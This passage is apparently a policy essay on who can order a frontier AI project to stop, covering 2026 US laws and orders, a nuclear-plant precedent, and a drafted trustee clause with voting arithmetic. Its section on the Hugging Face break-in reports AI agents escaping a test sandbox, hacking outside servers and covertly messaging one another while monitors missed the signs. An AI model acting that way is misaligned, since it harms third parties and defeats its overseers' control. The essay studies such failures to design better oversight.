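The American state laws do not provide for stop orders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm,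 but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this rule.

SB 53 can still support a pause indirectly. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation when a company breaks its own published framework, so a promise to pause has some legal force if the framework includes it. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, although the reasons it gave were about competitors.

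California's legislature had passed a stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million and used a very large amount of computing power, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to write down when it would do this, and consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers. The attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

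SB 1047 would mainly have made sure that a stop was technically possible. It would have left the decision to the developer, unless a court intervened. The shutdown requirement would not have covered copies that other people had already downloaded, because no developer can switch those off.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The White House says six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor may find a reason to stop a project, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company act on it.

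### The June order against Anthropic

In June 2026, a US government directive under export law led Anthropic to take two frontier models offline. The directive, received on 12 June, ordered the company to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everybody because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

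A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce regularly sends companies private letters telling them that they need a licence for particular exports, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

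The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights (the numbers it learns in training) or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't have that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

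The companies and officials didn't wait for a court. On 26 June Commerce let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to DW, it lifted the controls altogether the next week, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them. Also on 26 June, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

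This is the strongest shutdown authority in the table if judged only by obedience, because hundreds of millions of people lost access within hours of a letter. But the order was crude, since it cut off users the government had no wish to cut off and didn't apply to training. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow, that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities, and that the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. Commerce published neither its evidence nor its reasons. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Just Security notes that some people therefore suspected the government of singling the company out. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the evidence, and the suspicion makes the next order easier to resist.

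Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It might still object to the details of such a statute.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were not supposed to have internet access. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They reached the internet through Artifactory, which supplied their software packages, and also used it to leave messages for one another.

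OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for what it stopped.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | Nothing; on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights | The compromised Artifactory; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
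| 20 July | The agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | ExploitGym |
| 23 July | Nothing new reported | All work on that family of research models, whose weights they locked |
| 25 July | Nothing new reported | All training and running of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | One more version from the same family was still running | That version |

The decisive stop came 23 days after the first decision to continue. By then the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

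On 27 June the on-call staff didn't understand what they were looking at. They could have recommended a stop, and nothing in the record suggests that a manager would have refused, so authority was not the problem. Around 26 May another team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't understand this in early July. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

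Stopping on 27 June might not have been enough either. OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations in early July, closed the holes it had found, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, the agents began getting out through a different flaw. A pause only helps if the people who end it have understood the cause, and OpenAI had not realised that a large group of agents was cooperating to find more flaws.

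Under OpenAI's new rule, if monitoring shows a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Had this applied on 27 June, staff would have needed a reason to continue, instead of looking for a reason to stop as they did. But the rule is only an expectation that OpenAI sets for its own staff, and it depends on monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company short of computing power will be tempted to cut back on the monitoring.

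No outside body in the table had the power to stop the agents. The research model was never on the market, so the European Commission probably had no authority over it. The Safety and Security Committee's express power covers releases, and state law provided for reports of serious incidents. Three outside researchers investigated afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August, more than a month after the company had stopped the evaluation.

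### The request for a pause in cryptography research

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American ones, got frontier companies to stop some of their research in 2026 without any known legal order. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used encryption, and they told the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says that Google also reported unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent, and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work.

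VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had. Google's cryptography research stopped in November, and one of the two people said Anthropic's had been on hold since October (Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*).

Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that did not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were strengthening safeguards to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

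These accounts can all be true, because a company can pause its search for new weaknesses, keep the findings locked away and still believe that a long halt would be a mistake. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company has stopped or is continuing with a smaller team. The reports of a pause come from anonymous sources, the companies have neither confirmed nor denied it, and the government has named no inspector.

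It is also hard to know why the companies complied, if they did. After the June order against Anthropic, each of them had seen what the government could do to a company's products. They may also have agreed with the NSA. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Breaking codes earns these companies little or no money, so they would lose far less money by pausing it than by pausing the training of their next main model. Their cooperation here is weak evidence that they would agree to pause that training.

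The NSA has since proposed firmer rules. It is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, a right to see significant findings first, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether these would be legal requirements, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the export of encryption software and eventually gave up.

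VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" that the public never knew about, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If that is right, the table understates how often somebody has stopped a frontier project. VandeHei calls the cooperation over encryption smart, proactive thinking. There is an obvious reason to keep a flaw in the encryption that banks use secret. But secrecy also means that a company has no published standard to meet, rivals can't tell whether everyone faces the same rules, and nobody can learn from a stop that failed.

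### Davis-Besse, 2001–02

No AI company has openly refused an order to stop, so the new powers haven't been tested in that way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has for decades had clear authority to shut down reactors, along with inspectors, engineers and published safety standards. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, it prepared to order a shutdown and then accepted a compromise.

In early 2001 engineers at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks in some of the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the nozzle could shoot out and cooling water would escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it closed the plant for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

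NRC staff doubted that the plant was safe to run for that long, and in November they drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. FirstEnergy then offered to stop on 16 February and to take precautions until then, such as running the reactor at a slightly lower temperature. The staff accepted and never issued the order. The new date was 47 days later than the draft order's deadline and 42 days earlier than FirstEnergy had wanted.

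After the plant closed, inspectors found the cracked nozzles they had feared. In early March workers also found that acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's lid, through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's pressure. NRC researchers later estimated that the lining could have burst after another two to 13 months of operation.

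The official reviews disagree about why the staff gave way. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. The inspector general also found that the agency seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law required only a lack of reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the finding about money and defended the decision as a technical judgement on the information available at the time. His defence has some merit, because the staff were worried about cracks but didn't know about the cavity, and the compromise closed the plant six weeks earlier than its owner wanted.

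In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so its staff used guidance meant for requests to change a plant's licence.

FirstEnergy also controlled most of the evidence. Its inspections in earlier years had been incomplete because boric acid deposits covered part of the lid, and in letters to the NRC it made those inspections sound better than they were. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the agency. The NRC had asked the company for the facts it needed to decide whether the plant had to close, at a time when closing would have been expensive.

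The Davis-Besse nuclear plant stayed closed for two years. The Government Accountability Office recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission write specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, but the commission disagreed that it needed any.

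## Drafting a shutdown power and testing it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the power to close Davis-Besse but no agreed way of deciding when to use it. Someone drafting a shutdown power for an AI company can agree on one in advance, and can borrow much from the rules for removing leaders. In both cases, the people deciding need reasons they can publish and a vote that nobody else can postpone. They also have to prepare the staff, suppliers and investors who could undo the decision.

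### How stopping a project differs from removing a leader

Dismissing a chief executive requires the most from people in the first few days, and a reversal becomes less likely with each quiet week. But shutting down an AI project requires engineers, managers and cloud suppliers to keep complying for as long as the shutdown lasts, and anyone with a copy of the model and enough computing power can restart the project.

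A stop also costs more the longer it lasts. A company that earns $55 million a day from a model loses $770 million in two weeks and almost $5 billion in 90 days. Some of the damage can outlast the stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites research finding that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Rivals may also catch up during a stop. The think tank CEPA argues that the June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off people who defend computer networks while Chinese competitors caught up.

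On the other hand, a stop can end without having failed, whereas Altman's return to OpenAI was a defeat for the directors who had dismissed him. American regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it, but the grounding had succeeded because airlines first had to make the required corrections to every aircraft. Because a stop can end this way, it is also easier to attack, since its opponents only have to bring the restart forward, not overturn the decision. The US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in less than three weeks, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) presents this change as part of a volatile policy.

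The people deciding on a shutdown also don't have to be more popular than the leader, because the chief executive can stay in office and may even announce the stop. Public opinion could help as well. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a September poll in which half of American adults said that AI development should pause. In July, according to Perez, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. Their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept a stop at their own company while its rivals carried on. A chief executive who opposes a stop can still turn it into a contest over who should lead.

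### What the published proposals would do

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system or service. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Several proposals from 2026 would create emergency powers.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House in July, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A rival House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, backed by 11 MPs, that would give ministers power over data centres and AI systems, TechRound reported. California's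 plan, described in Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power an outsider should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse one.

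| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Trigger | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident | Running the model, user access, a type of use, or the whole system |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release and internal use |
| British amendment | Secretary of State | A catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or life | Data centres and AI systems |
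| California's plan | The state | An emergency | Dangerous models |
| Anthropic's proposal | The government | A model fails its tests | Release |

Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers who want kill switches leave it unclear who decides, what gets shut off, and when. The FRONTIER Act specifies most of this in detail, and a company can copy parts of it without waiting for Congress.

### A model clause

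Larkfield is an invented AI company with 3,000 employees. It rents its computing power and earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, almost all of it from one model. Its chief executive and a few allies hold 60 percent of the shareholder votes. The following clause would go in its charter.

> 1. *Holder.* Five trustees may order Larkfield to stop training, releasing or using a model. They own no shares in Larkfield or its rivals. Each serves a single seven-year term and stays until a successor takes office.
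> 2. *Trigger.* The trustees may act if they reasonably believe that a model has reached a danger level in Larkfield's published safety framework before the safeguards are ready, that a model has escaped its test environment, or that Larkfield has withheld evidence they asked for.
> 3. *Vote.* Two trustees can order a stop of up to 30 days. Three can extend it by up to 90 days at a time.
> 4. *Interim rule.* Any one trustee, or the head of security, can pause a model for 72 hours while the trustees meet, but not twice on the same facts. An order takes effect on delivery and stays in effect during an appeal.
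> 5. *Reasons.* Within three days of an order, the trustees publish the facts behind it. They may leave out details that would help an attacker, but must say what kind of detail they left out.
> 6. *Computing and files.* Larkfield's computing suppliers agree to carry out the trustees' orders directly. Nobody can load a stopped model without a key that the trustees' custodian holds. In each order, the trustees list what must keep running, such as logs and safety monitoring.
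> 7. *Pay.* An outside trustee holds six months of salaries and pays the staff as usual during a stop.
> 8. *Restart.* In each order, the trustees state what evidence will end it. Once an outside tester confirms that evidence, the trustees must lift the order within seven days, in stages if they wish.
> 9. *Appeal.* Larkfield can appeal to three retired judges, who decide within 21 days whether the trustees had reasonable grounds.
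> 10. *Amendment.* Changing this clause requires the votes of four trustees and a majority of shareholders. A change takes effect after a year, and never during a stop.

The holder is a body of outsiders, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's board, which overlaps with the company's.

The triggers are observable events, because in June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff saw signs they didn't understand and let a test continue. The FRONTIER Act sets a higher bar. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft with a similar limit, and that critics accused it of letting companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. A high bar makes sense for a government that can shut down any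 company, but trustees who had seen only strange network traffic could not have met it, even though the traffic turned out to matter.

Clause 3 sets the threshold low because a majority of senators voted to convict Trump in 2021 and he was still acquitted. The interim rule follows South Korea's automatic suspension of impeached presidents.

When OpenAI's directors removed Altman in 2023, they gave no examples of his conduct, so clause 5 sets a deadline for giving reasons. The trustees' evidence may also come from someone with an interest in the outcome. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the flaw behind the June order reportedly came to light through Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The trustees should therefore publish who found the problem as well as what it was. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the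 rule of law requires people to know the rules in time to follow them, which is a reason to publish the danger levels before anyone reaches them.

The directors of Ben & Jerry's couldn't carry out their own decisions, so clause 6 gives the trustees control over the machinery. A fine alone might not be enough, because a company could treat it as a business expense. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's website, ignoring an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act could cost up to $20 million a day, well under half of what Larkfield's model earns in a day. The FRONTIER Act adds up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, which few managers would risk.

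Controlling the machinery is harder when a model acts on its own. Perez lists six places to interrupt such a system: the model, its links to tools, the server running the agent program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Stopping the system at one place can leave it working at another, and messages already sent can't be recalled. A careless stop can also cause harm. In 2013, firefighters in Nantes, Quebec, shut down a parked oil train's burning locomotive, which had been maintaining pressure in the air brakes. The train later rolled into Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. Each shutdown order must therefore specify what has to keep running.

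Clause 7 exists because OpenAI's staff had a share sale at stake in 2023. If Larkfield's employees earn $400,000 a year on average, 90 days of pay would cost about $300 million, compared with almost $5 billion in lost revenue.

The restart rule is modeled on the 737 MAX grounding order, which set no date for the planes to fly again. An outside tester could still miss a flaw, as OpenAI did before it resumed its cyber evaluations in July 2026, so restarting in stages is worth the delay.

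The 2010 drilling halt shaped the appeal. A court blocked the halt as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. Larkfield's judges therefore ask only whether there were grounds to stop the model in question. The FRONTIER Act's timetable is tighter than it first appears. A developer can wait ten days before asking for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to rule on the request. A temporary order lapses after 45 days at the latest, so the Secretary could have as few as five days left to issue a final one.

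Clause 10 bars changes during a stop because Imran Khan tried to dissolve Pakistan's parliament before it could vote him out.

### How many votes a stop should take

Suppose that each trustee, faced with a real danger, votes for a stop with probability *p*, and that none of them influences the others. The chance that exactly *k* of *n* trustees vote for it is given by the binomial formula:

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

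C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. The next term is the chance that all of those *k* people vote for the stop, and the last is the chance that none of the others do. With five trustees and *p* at 0.6, there are ten possible groups of three, so the chance of exactly three votes is 10 × 0.216 × 0.16, or about 35 percent. The chance of exactly four votes is about 26 percent, and of five, about 8 percent. If a stop needs at least three votes, it passes about 68 percent of the time.

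If pressure from the company halves each trustee's probability of voting for a stop to 0.3, the chance of a stop falls by more than half, to 16 percent. If a stop needs only two votes, its chance is 91 percent without pressure and 47 percent with it.

The drawback of a two-vote rule is more false stops. If each trustee wrongly votes to stop a safe model with probability 0.1, a three-vote rule produces a false stop 0.9 percent of the time and a two-vote rule 8.1 percent. If a false alarm leads to a vote every three months for five years, the chance of at least one false stop is about 16 percent under the three-vote rule and 82 percent under the two-vote rule.

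Whether it is worth lowering the threshold from three votes to two depends on how often the danger is real. Suppose one alarm in 20 is real and the trustees are under pressure only when it is. Over 20 alarms, the lower threshold raises the chance of stopping the real danger by 31 percentage points and adds about 1.4 false stops on average. It is worthwhile if failing to stop a real danger would do more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a false stop. A 30-day stop costs Larkfield about $1.65 billion in revenue, so the danger would have to do more than roughly $7.4 billion in damage. A drafter can dispute all of these numbers but has to assume something like them to choose any threshold.

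Any one of the five trustees can order the 72-hour pause. Even under pressure, at least one would do so in 83 percent of cases of real danger. At least one would also do so in 41 percent of false alarms. If there were four false alarms a year and each pause cost $165 million, the unnecessary pauses would cost Larkfield a little over 1 percent of its revenue.

#### When trustees move together

The formula assumes that the trustees decide independently. The figures for *p* at 0.3 allow for pressure on everyone but still assume that each trustee reacts to it independently. Real trustees read the same briefing, get calls from the same chief executive and watch one another. At the extreme, five trustees who always voted as a block would stop a dangerous model 60 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time, whether the rule required one vote or all five.

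If the trustees vote as a block half the time and independently the other half, a two-vote rule stops a real danger about 76 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent if they always vote independently. A three-vote rule gives false stops 5.4 percent of the time instead of 0.9 percent, because requiring a third vote adds little protection when they vote as a block. Larkfield could reduce block voting by giving the trustees separate advisers and asking each for a written opinion before they meet. Neither measure helps if all the trustees depend on the company for facts.

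### A permission that lapses

Larkfield could instead receive permission to run a model for 90 days at a time, which lapses unless four of the five trustees renew it. If all five trustees vote, this has the same effect as a two-vote stop, because two refusals are enough to stop the model. But a missing vote counts toward stopping the model only under the renewal rule.

| Rule | Stops a real danger | Stops it under pressure | Stops a safe model |
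|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five vote to stop | 68% | 16% | 0.9% |
| Two of five vote to stop | 91% | 47% | 8.1% |
| Permission lapses unless four of five renew | 91% | 47% | 8.1% |
| Two votes to stop, one seat empty | 82% | 35% | 5.2% |
| Permission lapses unless four renew, one seat empty | 97% | 76% | 34% |

If trustees must vote to stop a project, an empty seat helps the company, much as empty seats on South Korea's Constitutional Court helped Yoon. If the project's permission lapses unless trustees renew it, the company has a strong reason to fill the seat quickly. Delay and abstention then also favour stopping. A frightened trustee can miss the meeting, which is much easier than voting openly against a chief executive. If only three trustees remain, the permission lapses however they vote.

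In 1898, the rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway required a driver who ran over a warning charge on the track to stop and then go on cautiously. If no further signal came, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite default. Its orders end after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary acts again, so a delay lets the model restart.

Governments could also use permissions that lapse. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses approval regulation, under which a developer would have to make a safety case before starting development, and compares it with how US agencies approve drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants. Chip makers could also enforce a lapse in hardware. Perez cites proposals for chips that stop working unless their licence key is renewed periodically.

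The main drawback, in the table's last row, is that a lapsing permission stops a safe model about a third of the time when one seat is empty. Two trustees can also threaten to withhold renewal to get something unrelated to safety, and a lapse may fall on a day when hospitals or banks depend on the model. The rule suits training runs better than models already in use, because a company can save a training run and resume it later without cutting off customers. Larkfield could use it for its largest runs, with a standby trustee who takes any empty seat within a week, and keep the voted stop for everything else.

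### Three tests

Suppose Larkfield's agents get out of a test environment and two trustees stop its newest model for 30 days. The chief executive thinks they have overreacted.

#### A mass resignation letter

On the third day, 2,400 of the 3,000 employees sign a letter saying they will move to a rival unless the trustees lift the stop. The same threat defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but Larkfield's trustees are in a better position because the employees haven't lost a popular leader and there is no successor who might change sides. The signers can wreck the company by leaving, but they can't restart the model because the custodian holds the key.

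Secure pay also gives employees less reason to sign the letter. In the earlier example, an employee with a similar job waiting elsewhere needed to be only 23 percent sure of success to sign. If secure salaries and a clear route to restarting removed three-quarters of what the employee would gain from an early end to the stop, the employee would need to be 55 percent sure. But salaries don't protect the value of shares, which would fall further the longer the stop lasted. Larkfield's contracts with its computing suppliers could also bar them from hiring its staff for 60 days, though this wouldn't stop a rival that isn't a supplier.

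The test exposes a mistake in clause 3. Everyone will know that the trustees need a third vote by day 30 to extend a stop, so the pressure on them will peak then. By the earlier figures, a three-vote extension would pass only 16 percent of the time under pressure, though trustees who have already voted for a stop would presumably be firmer. It would be better to let two trustees extend a stop as well, and to rely on the restart rule and the judges to end a stop that is no longer justified.

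#### An amendment that abolishes the holder

On the tenth day, the chief executive's allies call a shareholder meeting to delete the clause. They have 60 percent of the votes, but clause 10 also requires four trustees to agree, and no change can take effect during a stop. This protection works only if the charter gives the trustees a special share that lets them block any change. If the clause were a company policy, management could rewrite it, as Anthropic's management did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

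The chief executive would probably try another way around the order, such as selling the model to a new company that never accepted the clause, or training a new model on the old one's answers and saying that the order doesn't cover it. To prevent both, orders under the FRONTIER Act would bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly acts with them, and would cover modified copies and later models trained largely on the stopped model's outputs. Larkfield's clause needs the same wording, and so do its supply contracts, because a new company would need computing power.

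The founders could resign and start again elsewhere, but they would have to leave the model files behind and raise new money, which would take much longer than winning a shareholder vote.

#### A call from a head of state

On the twelfth day, the president phones the chair of the trustees, says the country needs the model, and asks the trustees to let it run. They should expect such a call. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Trump was due to sign an order in May 2026 that set up a voluntary review of new models. His former AI adviser David Sacks phoned him on the morning of the ceremony, and the White House called it off about three hours before it was due to start. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, but a single call had been enough to delay even a voluntary measure.

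Under the clause, the chair can't lift the stop alone, and the other trustees have to vote on evidence that an outside tester has confirmed. Larkfield should add a rule that the trustees publish any official request about a stop within three days. A president may still threaten the company's contracts or export licences. The trustees own no shares, so they have less to lose than Nvidia's directors did, but resisting would put other people's jobs and savings at risk.

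The clause is weakest here, because no company document overrides a lawful government order. Officials may also make a request before they issue an order. In June, they first asked Anthropic to pause the release of its models and issued the export directive after the request failed, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

The FRONTIER Act would only partly help. It would make its own procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but it has no similar rule against pressing a company to resume. The Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss, could also cancel an order or let it lapse. The Secretary would have to publish the reasons for cancelling it and tell Congress within seven days why it had ended, which would at least create a record.

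### Coups, mistakes and rivals

Two trustees who can stop a company's main product could use the threat to force out the chief executive. Madison worried about much the same thing when he argued against suspending impeached presidents. The best protection in the clause is that every order must state what evidence about the model will end it, so an order cannot name the chief executive's resignation as the condition. Trustees should also be barred from working for Larkfield for some years afterwards, since the legislators who removed Peru's presidents often stood to gain from the vacancy. If the chief executive is the problem, perhaps because he hid test results, the trustees can stop the model and leave the board to decide whether to keep him.

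A government power carries a greater risk of favouritism. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to apply the June controls to other companies' models with similar abilities, and that the defence secretary, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the controls. This doesn't prove the order was a punishment, but a published standard for every developer would have made that suspicion easier to test.

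The trustees may also be wrong. On the numbers above, a two-vote rule makes a false stop quite likely over five years. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would itself bring disaster. That could happen if, for example, an attacker forged an order and switched off a model that other systems rely on. Larkfield's suppliers should therefore confirm each order with two trustees through separate channels.

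Failing to act seems to be the more common mistake. Perez used two language models to sort 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that the system was not stopped in 972 of them. In 340 of those, someone could have stopped it but nobody did. In the other 632, the means or the authority to stop it was missing. A database of harms leaves out most of the stops that worked, so the true share of cases without a stop is probably lower.

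The missing element was usually legal authority, but in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that act on their own, it was technical. Most of those systems were vehicles and robots, so they are a poor guide to frontier models. The cases still suggest that a clause giving trustees authority over AI agents won't achieve much unless someone has also built the means to stop the agents.

The hardest objection to answer is that one company stopping alone achieves little. Even PauseAI (2024), which campaigns for a halt, says nobody can expect companies or countries to give up their competitive advantage for long while others carry on, so it wants a global pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity for the world to halt AI development together if it ever decides to. Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies go further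 with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

What a single stop achieves depends on the danger. If Larkfield's own agents are breaking into other companies' computers, stopping them ends that danger, whatever rivals do. If the danger is an ability that a rival will also have soon, the stop mostly delays it. A company six months ahead that stops for three months loses half its lead if the rival keeps up its pace, and a six-month stop loses all of it.

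Timing also matters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that an AI system is fairly simple to shut down while it runs only in data centres, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. A shutdown at one company can therefore help a lot if it happens before the model's files get out, even if a rival builds something similar a few months later.

Larkfield's trustees could also send rivals and regulators a confidential account of what they found. A competitor with a similar model would then have the same reason to check its own, and its staff would find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned them.
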